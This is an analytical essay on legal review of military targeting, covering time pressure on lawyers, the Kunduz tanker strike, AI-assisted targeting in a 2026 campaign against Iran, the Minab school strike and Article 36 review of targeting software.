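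Congress could settle much of the argument about the boats by comparing dated copies of the Southern Command lawyer's advice, the drafts of the Justice Department's opinion and Hegseth's order of August 2025. These would show whether anyone answered the lawyer's reasoning before the order went out. Hegseth could also show the armed services committees, in a closed session, some cases in which a lawyer's objection changed one of his decisions and the lawyer kept the job. A few such cases would be better evidence of lawyers' independence than another promise to respect it.

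The evidence so far favors the critics' case about the top of the system. Hegseth described the dismissed lawyers as obstacles to orders, and he assigned judge advocates to civilian work even as he complained that they were doing such work. Much less is known about strike cells, where most judge advocates who review targets may be giving the same advice as before.

### Proposals to protect military lawyers

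If the Secretary removes a Judge Advocate General, the defence act for 2026 requires him to tell Congress why within five days after the removal takes effect. This may embarrass a secretary who has no good reason, but it comes too late to prevent the removal.

West wants Congress to go further by restoring the third star, allowing a Judge Advocate General to be removed only for good cause, and giving each Judge Advocate General sole authority over the postings of the lawyers in their service. The last two proposals depend on each other. If a secretary can still replace the Judge Advocate General at will, giving that officer control of every lawyer's postings would make the whole corps easier for the secretary to control.

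None of these measures would have changed what reportedly happened to Southern Command's lawyer in August 2025. He was free to object and had a reporting chain, and the accounts do not say that he lost his post. Lawyers outside the Defense Department overruled him in secret. Publishing the Justice Department's opinion, as Just Security has urged, would help more, because other lawyers could then test its reasoning and a judge advocate who disagreed would know which arguments to answer.

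## How speed limits legal review

Even a lawyer who is free to object needs time to find out whether there are grounds to do so. The lawyer may have weeks before a planned strike but only minutes in dynamic targeting, which accounted for about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State.

Commanders often have good reasons to hurry, since a target such as a rocket launcher may fire and drive away. Deptula (2023), a retired American air commander, told a conference of lawyers that he was "obsessed with closing kill chains as quickly as possible" within legal and moral limits. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and he called military lawyers an essential link in it. Better sensors and software can speed up most of the other links, but a lawyer still has to read the evidence and ask questions.

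### What goes missing

Lawyers told Jones that they were "fact happy" with planned targets, meaning that they trusted the intelligence, but they often admitted to serious gaps in it when the target was dynamic. If a lawyer learns that nobody has looked behind a house, they can ask for another drone flight when there is a day to spare, but with two minutes they have to either advise against a strike that may be lawful or accept an identification that nobody has tested. Commanders in a hurry also want the conclusion first and may not hear the rest of the advice.

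During the war against the Islamic State, the commander of a special operations headquarters in Baghdad cleared many thousands of strikes in Iraq, according to Jones's Lieber Institute article. Lawyers, the controllers who direct aircraft onto targets, and other staff all had to approve a strike. Each of them had a table tennis paddle that was red on one side and green on the other, and the commander authorised the strike once every paddle was green. A military official who worked there told Jones that this sometimes took seconds.

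The paddles had the advantage that the commander could not forget to ask the lawyer, and the lawyer could object without interrupting a senior officer. A red paddle apparently held up the strike, which is more power than American lawyers formally have. The "seconds" may have covered only the final vote, after the staff had watched the target for much longer.

But a lawyer may need to give a qualified answer, such as "yes, if the truck is still clear of the market" or "lawful, but a general has to approve it". The first would presumably appear as green and the second as red, and the commander would not learn the reason unless somebody explained it. Explaining a red paddle takes time, and a lawyer with doubts might feel some pressure to agree when the other paddles are green. Jones does not report how often the lawyers showed red, so it is unclear from his account whether their vote was a real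 check or a formality.

The lawyers in Baghdad were in the room, but others told Jones that a pager or phone had woken them in the middle of the night for a split-second decision based on limited information. A lawyer may be in the shower or on the far side of the base when the call comes, and units near the front may not have a lawyer at all. If several operations are running at once, the lawyer has to choose which to follow. A strike that looks routine will probably get less attention, even though closer examination might show that it isn't routine.

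Jones cites an investigation by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which found that time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. Haste probably explains part of the difference. But time-sensitive strikes are also more common when troops are under fire or a target is moving, so the comparison does not show how many lives a slower legal review would save.

### Ninety minutes at Kunduz

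In September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank about five kilometres from a German base. Colonel Georg Klein, the base's commander, ordered American jets to bomb them. The strike killed or injured up to 142 people, according to DW, and many of the dead were civilians.

Klein did not consult his legal adviser, and he later explained why to a closed session of a parliamentary inquiry (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll*, 2010). The adviser was an officer who gave legal advice only as a side duty, and Klein would have had to wake him. It was well after midnight, the staff had been through a day of heavy fighting and expected another, and Klein wanted to let them sleep. He did not think they could tell him anything new. He added that a lieutenant colonel, apparently the same officer, had agreed the next day with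 his reading of the rules of engagement and would have given the same advice that night.

Klein also testified that he had felt under time pressure because another unit in trouble might need the aircraft and the tankers might come free at any moment. The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010) reported this part of his evidence, but the events in the full transcript unfolded more slowly. At about 12.15 a.m. Klein refused to let an American B-1 bomber attack because he did not know enough, and he dismissed its crew's suggestion of eight 500-pound bombs as absurd. The B-1 left to refuel. Two F-15s arrived at 1.08, and their bombs hit the sandbank at 1.49. By his own account, Klein had considered the decision for almost an hour and a half, and waking his adviser would presumably have taken a few minutes.

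The adviser might have questioned Klein's heavy reliance on an informant who said that only insurgents were at the tankers. At Klein's request, an intelligence officer asked the informant seven more times and got the same answer each time, but this was still one person's word. The adviser might also have asked what had happened to the tankers' drivers. Klein assumed that the hijackers had separated them from the vehicles, as other hijackers had done a few days earlier, and told the inquiry he had not known that a surviving driver was nearby. But according to a NATO investigation reported by *Der Spiegel*, he knew that at least one innocent civilian was there. The Local reported that the investigators also concluded that he had "isolated himself from the system of mutual control".

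The case shows that a commander who feels short of time may not ask for legal advice even when there is time to get it. A part-time adviser who had just woken up might well have agreed with Klein, so legal advice might not have saved anyone. Article 82 did not oblige Klein to ask for it, and German federal prosecutors dropped their investigation of him later in 2010.

### A thousand targets in a day

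The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, moved far faster than anything at Kunduz. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). This was ten times as many as they could have processed before they had the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find and manage targets.

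A second figure comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. He said in a sworn declaration that American forces had used "over 2,000 munitions" on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, with the help of Grok, an AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The declaration supported the government's attempt to get a pollution lawsuit dismissed over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) points out that Stanley did not explain how military staff had used Grok. The lawsuit gave him an obvious reason to stress the model's usefulness, but less reason to inflate the number of targets.

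To see what such a pace could mean for legal review, suppose five lawyers were always on duty and did nothing but review targets, with one lawyer per target. In 24 hours they would have 5 × 24 × 60 = 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. In 96 hours they would have 28,800 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each of 2,000 targets.

These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of what happened. The number of lawyers on duty is not public, and several headquarters may have shared the work. Staff had also reviewed many of the targets before the war began. If lawyers had already cleared 800 of the first 1,000, the same five would have had 36 minutes for each of the others. But targets arrive unevenly. If 100 came in during one hour, the five lawyers would have three minutes for each.

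The calculation is more useful for comparing the old pace with the new one. If 1,000 targets a day is a tenfold increase, the earlier limit was about 100, and the same five lawyers would have had 72 minutes for each target. Software that produces targets ten times as fast cuts the time for legal review of each target by 90 percent, unless the headquarters adds lawyers or does more of the review beforehand.

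Seven minutes is probably enough to check the no-strike list, but not to find out how old the intelligence is or whether two reports share a source. A review done months earlier saves time on the day of the strike, but the facts behind it may have changed. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that haste was the cause.

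In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by May. He said that the department's software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to coordinate targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" can refer only to part of the process. He did not mention legal review of the strikes, but he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, were giving the department's staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Such guidance might help a lawyer find a rule faster, but it would not show who was in a building.

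Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, which is harder to resist when time is short. Most of the bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June would require some form of human control, but Just Security notes that they don't specify how much time a person needs for that control to be effective.

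### The argument from large wars

Some military lawyers think American forces review too much, at least for the wars they may have to fight next. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden argued this in "The Eighteenth Gap" (*Military Review*, 2021), which added a legal gap to the 17 the Army had already listed in its readiness for a large war. They argued that commanders had come to expect a degree of restraint that suited counterinsurgency but that the law did not require. EJIL: Talk!'s *Closing the Gaps* explains Pede's view that, after decades of restrictive rules of engagement, people had begun to treat policy choices as legal rules.

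In Afghanistan, a headquarters might watch a house for days and then call off a lawful strike because killing a single civilian could turn a village against the government. But if an enemy artillery battery is shelling a brigade and will move in ten minutes, waiting for a formal damage estimate and a general's approval before firing back will give the guns time to move and kill more of the brigade's soldiers from their next position. A large war may involve hundreds of such guns, and the enemy may be jamming the radios that connect the brigade to its lawyer.

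The Lieber Institute's *Reexamining the Law of War for Great Power Competition* also urges officials to abandon "the policies of a foregone era" and apply the law of armed conflict itself, which is less restrictive. An Army publication on DVIDS, the American military's media service, raises the concern that senior leaders will fall back on rules of engagement that specified in great detail when a commander had to be involved.

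Pede and Hayden have a good case against routine reviews that only policy requires. The law does not require a lawyer's opinion on every artillery mission, and a commander who knows which limits are legal and which are policy can decide faster. But that speed depends on commanders knowing the law well, and the Army publication warns that a poor understanding of it makes violations more likely.

Their argument is much weaker against checks that the law does require. Even in a large war, a commander has to take feasible precautions. Verifying the target may be easy when guns are firing from an open field, but it is harder when the front line runs through a city. An article in War on the Rocks objects that returning to the "basics" of the law overlooks the greater danger to civilians in large wars.

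Policy limits may also remain. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) predicts that rules of engagement will play a significant role in a war between great powers, because governments would use them to keep the war limited. A president who fears nuclear escalation may want to approve some strikes personally, even if the delay is inconvenient for the brigade.

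The argument also depends on a clearer line between law and policy than exists. In a study of how American military lawyers are preparing for large wars, Modirzadeh (2025) argues that institutional culture, professional memory and perceived strategic necessity, as well as treaties and state practice, shape how they read the law. So a lawyer who tries to remove only policy restrictions may also remove some that other lawyers consider legally binding.

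### When the attacker sets the pace

The legal dispute about speed is about the meaning of the word "feasible". Many states take it to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An attacker with ten minutes therefore has to do less checking than one with ten days. The definition does not address whether it matters who caused the shortage of time.

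Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, accepts that what is feasible depends on context. But it argues that a military cannot use a lack of time to verify targets as an excuse if it lost that time by choosing an AI-enabled method of warfare. Otherwise a military could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

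A commander could reply that speed is a military consideration. Hitting 1,000 targets on the first day may destroy missile launchers before the enemy can hide them, and a slower campaign might last longer and kill more people. The duty to warn civilians already has an exception that allows for surprise. Attackers usually choose when to strike, so if the law disregarded any time pressure they had created themselves, they could seldom claim to be short of time.

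Human Rights Watch is right to reject speed as a blanket excuse, but a rule that ignored the reasons for speed would go too far. A better test is how much harm would have come from delaying the strike on the particular target. If a launcher is about to fire, a delay of even a few minutes may get people killed. An office building that the enemy has used for twenty years will usually still be there in an hour, and if it has to be hit in the opening salvo, staff can check it again the day before.

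The duty to take precautions applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. It covers the officers who decide how many targets to strike on the first day and how many lawyers and analysts will be on shift. If they plan 1,000 strikes with enough staff to check only 100, when they could have added staff or spread out the less urgent strikes, they should not be able to claim that proper checks were infeasible. Legal review was more clearly feasible at Kunduz, where Klein could have sent someone to wake his adviser while he kept watching the tankers.

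## Approving categories of target in advance

Lawyers can do much of their work before decisions become urgent. Pre-clearance is legal approval given in advance to a list of targets, a category of target or a level of expected civilian harm, so that individual strikes need less review or none. A campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day would be very difficult to run without it. How far pre-clearance weakens legal review depends on what the lawyer approved and what has changed by the time of the strike.

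### Five things a lawyer can approve early

Staff can draw up a list of named targets long before a war. In *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, Tony Montgomery describes joining a planning group for Kosovo in July 1998, about eight months before NATO began bombing. He was the lawyer in the group that reviewed all fixed targets, and staff refined the target sets as war became more likely. A lawyer in that position can study the folder on each building. Montgomery warns that there are always assumptions, such as whether people will be present, and that these usually become clear only after somebody has sorted through the facts.

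A commander may also approve attacks on a type of object, such as mobile missile launchers, wherever crews later find one. The lawyer then reviews a description of the type rather than the particular launcher that a crew attacks.

A senior authority may also declare an enemy group hostile. Under American rules of engagement, troops may then attack its members once they have identified them, without waiting for a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Lawyers do their main work before the declaration, when they assess whether there is an armed conflict with the group, the question at issue in the dispute over the boat strikes.

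Artillery units work from tables. In the American Army, the staff writes an attack guidance matrix, which lists types of enemy target and how soon to fire at each, with which weapon and to what effect. A companion table, the target selection standards, sets how accurate and how recent a sighting must be. The tables might require gunners to fire rockets at any enemy mortar that radar has located to within 100 metres in the past ten minutes, but to refer an enemy headquarters to the commander for a decision. If a lawyer has reviewed the tables at a planning meeting, the battery can fire back at a mortar without calling a lawyer first.

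The last form is a preset number of expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needs more senior approval. American forces have called this number the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

| Form of pre-clearance | What the lawyer reviews | When | What is left to check at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named targets | The folder on each target, including its function, the evidence and the civilians nearby | Days to years before | Whether the place still has that function, and who is there now |
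| Type of object | A description, and the reason such objects are lawful targets | Before or early in the campaign | Whether this object fits the description, and the risk to people around it |
| Group declared hostile | The legal basis for attacking members, and how the orders define membership | Before the declaration | Whether this person is a member and still able to fight, and the risk to others |
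| Artillery guidance | The target types, weapons and restricted areas | Each planning cycle | Whether the sighting meets the standard, and whether civilians or protected sites are close |
| Number of expected civilian deaths | The levels of approval, and how staff make the estimate | Before or early in the campaign | Nearly everything: the target's status, precautions and proportionality |

A lawyer who approves a casualty limit in advance knows nothing about the strikes that will fall below it, so the approval cannot be a finding that those strikes are proportionate. Approving a named building at least involves looking at evidence about that building.

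### The argument that early review loses nothing

Reviewing categories of target in advance gives the lawyer more time than a dynamic strike allows. It also gives every shift the same answer, and a brigade can still use that answer when the enemy is jamming its radios. The brigade gains little by asking whether enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets if they were lawful targets a few days earlier.

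This argument is convincing for rocket launchers because they come close to meeting all four of its premises. The members of the category must be alike in every legally relevant way. The people who fire must be able to tell what belongs to the category. The facts must be the same as when the lawyer examined them. Because each of these conditions will sometimes fail, someone must also notice the exceptions and stop the strike.

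### Are the members of the category legally alike?

In November 2015 American aircraft destroyed 116 tanker trucks in eastern Syria that were carrying oil for the Islamic State. The oil helped pay for the enemy's war, which made the trucks lawful targets under the broad American reading of the law of war. But the drivers were probably civilians, according to Colonel Steve Warren, the campaign's spokesman, so aircraft dropped leaflets about 45 minutes before the attack telling them to run. The trucks could be approved as a category only with a condition about the people inside.

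Strikes grouped only by their expected death toll can differ widely. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the Israeli military issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wide range of militants and military sites in Gaza, with up to 20 civilians put at risk in each strike. In earlier wars there, according to the *Times*, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely ten or more. In April 2024, the Israeli publication *+972 Magazine* quoted intelligence officers as saying that the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on occasion more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

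The Israeli military acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. In response to the April reports, it said that its procedures require it to assess each target individually, and that it does not strike when it expects excessive harm.

The reported number and the official statement are compatible if 20 was only a limit on what an officer could approve alone. Officers would then have refused many strikes expected to kill ten people because the target was minor. If they instead treated 20 as permission, they approved strikes on a guard on the same terms as strikes on the head of a rocket unit, and strikes with estimates below 20 got no proportionality check. Records of strikes that officers refused despite estimates under the limit would help to settle this, but Israel has not published them.

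A limit on each strike also doesn't limit the total. The *Times* reported a second order, on 8 October, that capped the number of civilians put at risk at 500 a day, which 25 strikes at the per-strike maximum would have used up. Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of targeting, told the paper that mid-ranking officers might read the cap as a quota. The military removed the cap two days after the order. In November 2023 it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

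Requiring approval from a higher authority does not always restrain strikes much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that year that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing strikes that were harder to justify, which that count would not include.

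Any such limit depends on the estimate, because an undercount lets too junior an officer make the decision. The *Times* reported that officers in Gaza often used a crude statistical model based on mobile phone use across a neighbourhood, whereas in earlier campaigns they had relied more on watching the particular building. Israel's chief military lawyer reportedly complained about this kind of weakness in her letter to the Southern Command.

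### Can people tell what belongs to it?

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists earlier mistaken strikes alongside more recent ones, including the October 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. According to the American military's investigation, the crew of a gunship were looking for a different building, which they believed the Taliban held. Their coordinates led to an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that roughly matched the description they had heard over the radio. Even sound legal advice about the intended building would not have protected the hospital.

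A month later, in the Iraqi city of Ramadi, American forces saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they had classified as an Islamic State fighting position, and they struck the building. A military review found that the object was a child. The New York Times obtained that review along with the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. The observers had correctly recorded the object as unknown. Pre-clearance needs a rule for unidentified objects, because a fighting position may be a lawful target, but an unidentified object inside it can change how much harm the strike will do.

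Both analysts and software can misidentify objects, even before any legal question arises. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and the Maven software roughly 60 per cent, with Maven falling below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, and in a real strike several people may look at the same object. But an error rate near 16 per cent would be serious if matching an object to an approved category were the only check left. Matching people to a category is harder still, whether an analyst or a program does it.

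### A school on the target list

The building that housed the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how the building changed between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three public entrances. Blue and pink decoration appeared on its walls, and markings for a sports pitch on the ground outside. All this was visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had been online for years.

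The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the American database of potential targets, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence behind it. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used the old record to create coordinates for the strike. At least two missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

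An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder, but did so in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. CNN's sources, as reported by the Turkish outlet Harici, said the database also issued automated alerts that the intelligence was out of date. They said a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

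Periodic checks may also fail to catch a mislabelled target. Senator Tim Kaine (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. If that is right, staff reviewed and renewed the entry, perhaps more than once, without discovering that the building was a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests how this could happen. Reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

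The Pentagon has not said publicly why the strike happened. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an investigator from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. By early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation replaced that review and was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

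Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. The investigators found that outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, according to a summary of that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline and IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) present AI as the cause, although it was only one of several reported factors. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

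The argument for pre-clearance does not hold for Minab, whichever of these factors mattered most. The old label was probably accurate when analysts first applied it, and a lawyer who cleared the site then could have been right. But the approval was still in place about a decade after the label stopped being accurate. American forces made a similar mistake in the Kosovo campaign when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

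No public account describes what the lawyers in the approval chain saw. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the error. That is true if the lawyer read only the classification, but a lawyer who asked for the date of the latest image, or who could see the automated alerts, would have had grounds to say that the target was not yet identified with enough certainty. The full report would be more useful if it disclosed whether anyone asked for the image date.

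### Who would notice the exception?

Checking whether targets still belong on a list takes time, so someone must be assigned to do it. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had in recent years used specialist teams to advise on the civilian environment. According to Just Security, the Pentagon cut the teams' staff to about 10 per cent of the original number, and several regional commands lost their whole team. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to the Bloomberg findings that Erfan relays, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

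Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Relying on one safeguard in this way can weaken the others. An analyst might renew an entry because he expects the software to catch anything odd, the commander might skip the alert because analysts have validated the entry, and the lawyer might rely on both. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

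Minab shows that an approval can still stand after a building has visibly changed and an analyst has seen the change. But a failure rate can't be calculated from one school among more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Staff may have removed dozens of clinics and schools from the same lists before the war, and nobody outside would know. Other errors may have killed fewer people and attracted less attention.

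### Expiry, re-validation and return to the lawyer

An approval should lapse unless somebody renews it. The period would depend on what the lawyer approved: perhaps 90 days for a building near homes, one planning cycle for artillery guidance, and a fixed review date for a casualty limit or a declaration that a group is hostile. When the date passes, the target should come off the strike list automatically. The alerts at Central Command were apparently only warnings, which a commander in a hurry could ignore.

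Re-validation has to involve examining the target again rather than just updating the date on its earlier classification. For a building, an analyst would compare a recent image with the one used for the original approval, search public sources for the address, and record what each source showed. This analyst should not be the one who first classified the site. Human Rights Watch credits American forces with using similar protections before the war, including drawing on multiple intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it.

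The record should name the person who did the check. According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge in the Minab case than a war crime, because it does not require intent to hit a school. A prosecutor would still have to show that a particular person was at fault for not updating the data, which is difficult when nobody is responsible for the entry.

A command can re-check all its targets in peacetime, but not in the last weekend before a war. Suppose it keeps 5,000 fixed targets and re-checks each one once a year, and each check takes an analyst two hours. That is 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. Checking every 90 days would take about 24, so the command might reserve the shorter interval for buildings close to civilians.

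Some changes cannot wait for the expiry date. They should suspend the approval and send the target back to the lawyer:

- **A change at the site**, such as a new wall, a separate entrance, playground markings or a regular flow of civilians.
- **A doubt from anyone in the process.** The analyst's note of 2019 should have reached whoever was responsible for the database entry. Kaine has asked Hegseth what formal procedure exists for this.
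- **A mismatch with the approved description**, including an object that observers cannot identify.
- **A different attack from the one the lawyer reviewed**, for example with a larger bomb, or in the daytime when the approval assumed an empty building.
- **A higher damage estimate**, or a target that has become less valuable since the commander accepted the risk to civilians.

Software can help detect some of these. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. This will help only if the flag stops the approval. Orders also matter. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, reminded his forces in May 2026 that the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians applies to "every target nomination" and every strike, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of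 duty to protect civilians*. His spokesman called the memo a general reminder, and the published passages set no expiry date.

Commanders will object that a strict expiry rule could make them miss a lawful target on the first night of a war, when a missile store's folder is out of date and there is no time to renew it. They will sometimes need an override. Each override should apply to only one target, so that nobody can dismiss the warnings on a whole list at once, and should require a written reason with a copy to the lawyer.

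## Legal review of targeting software before it is used

If a targeting program mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, a lawyer who checks its target nominations one at a time may catch some of the errors, but the fault will recur at every headquarters that runs the program. Reviewing the program before anyone relies on it could reveal the fault. The law of armed conflict already requires such a review for weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

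Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers AI decision-support systems, meaning software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide.

### Is targeting software a "means of warfare"?

Some software is so closely tied to a weapon that reviewers treat the two as one system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and fires an interceptor in one continuous process. Decision-support software stops before the firing stage. Lavender, an Israeli program, marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and another called Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Analysts then vet the suggestions, and officers choose the targets and weapons.

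Buchan argues that the targeting programs Lavender and Gospel are means of warfare. He relies on a common definition, which covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. The two programs help staff find people and buildings to attack, so they meet the definition even though humans make the final decision. He would exclude software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate.

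The first of two main objections is that "means" used to be little more than another word for weapons, and some states still review only weapons. The United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", and a 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. A program that ranks buildings would fall outside that definition.

The second objection is that Buchan's test covers too much. Almost everything in a headquarters affects targeting, including the translation software and the spreadsheet that holds the target list. His exception for maps is also hard to defend, because American forces reportedly relied on an outdated map when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

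Under a narrower test, software would need a review only if it proposed or ranked particular people or objects for attack, or supplied a fact that staff would treat as a reason to attack them. Lavender and Gospel would need a review. A translation program would need one only if staff used it on intercepted calls to identify targets.

According to Buchan, Klonowska's 2020 article on Article 36 suggests that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concludes that the important point is that they are at least methods of warfare, which states must also review. A method is the general way in which a force uses its equipment, as opposed to the tactics of a particular unit. Reviewing methods is useful in practice because the danger often comes from how a program and a procedure are combined. A list of suspected fighters is less dangerous if an analyst spends a day on each name than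 if the analyst spends a minute and the force then bombs the person's home.

The case for review is stronger than the case against it, at least for software that nominates targets. If a program allows a force to attack ten times as many targets, it may affect civilians more than a new type of bomb, which lawyers would certainly review. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets, regardless of how Article 36 is interpreted. A headquarters cannot judge how much checking each nomination needs unless it knows how often its software is wrong.

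### Which states have to carry out reviews?

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol and must comply with Article 36. Yet fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States and Israel, whose targeting software has attracted the most attention, have not joined the protocol, but both review weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way for a state to make sure it used only lawful means of warfare, but did not say that it had a duty to conduct them.

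The ICRC argues that every state has such a duty, because the Geneva Conventions require all states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees that this older obligation requires a review before a military fields something new, but he thinks it does not require one during study and development. It also covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas reviewers under Article 36 must consider all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law. The difference could matter for a program that finds targets by monitoring the phones of a whole city.

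States usually keep their reviews secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lawyer examined a given program, or what conditions the lawyer attached.

### What the reviewing lawyer needs to know

The treaty does not say who must do the review. A commander in the field could do it with a legal adviser, but Buchan doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to engineers who have it. A standing team of lawyers and technical experts is better suited to the work. A state that buys a system has to assess it for itself, so the team cannot simply accept the manufacturer's assurances or another government's review. A defence ministry therefore needs a contract that gives its reviewers access to the software, its test results and information about its training data.

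Reviewers should start with a description of the intended use that is specific enough to test, such as "finds rocket launchers in satellite images of open country, for an analyst to confirm" rather than "supports targeting." A vague description also makes it easier to dismiss a foreseeable problem as misuse, because Article 36 concerns normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

Reviewers next need to know where the training examples came from, who labelled them, and which places and people they leave out. They also need to know what data the program will use in service. Even a program that recognises buildings perfectly could nominate a school as a target if it takes the building's function from an old database entry like the one for Minab.

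A supplier may give a single accuracy figure, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a program sorts the 100,000 adults in a city, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilians. The resulting list has 900 fighters and 990 civilians. The program has classified 98.9 per cent of the adults correctly, yet more than half of the people it flagged are civilians. The lawyer should therefore ask what share of the people the program flags would be flagged wrongly in a realistic population.

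The lawyer also needs separate error rates for each type of target and setting, since a program that performs well in the desert may fail in a town or, as Maven did, in bad weather. Getting those figures takes a lot of testing. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent. For ten types of target in three settings, testers would need 9,000 cases to have the same assurance about each of the 30 combinations.

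Even 9,000 cases will not include everything that happens in a war. Testers should also show the program unfamiliar things, such as a new type of truck or a town after an earthquake, and record whether it signals uncertainty or makes a confident guess. An enemy may also try to fool the program. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military vehicle. He also warns that good test results are less reassuring when nobody can explain them, because the program may have got the right answers by luck.

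Finally, reviewers need to see the screen that analysts will use. An analyst may react differently to "possible launcher, image 40 days old" than to a red square marked "hostile", even if the underlying calculation is the same. Because of automation bias, reviewers also need to know the error rate of the analyst and program together. Testers can measure this by mixing false nominations with real ones, giving analysts the time they would have in an operation, and counting how many false ones they approve.

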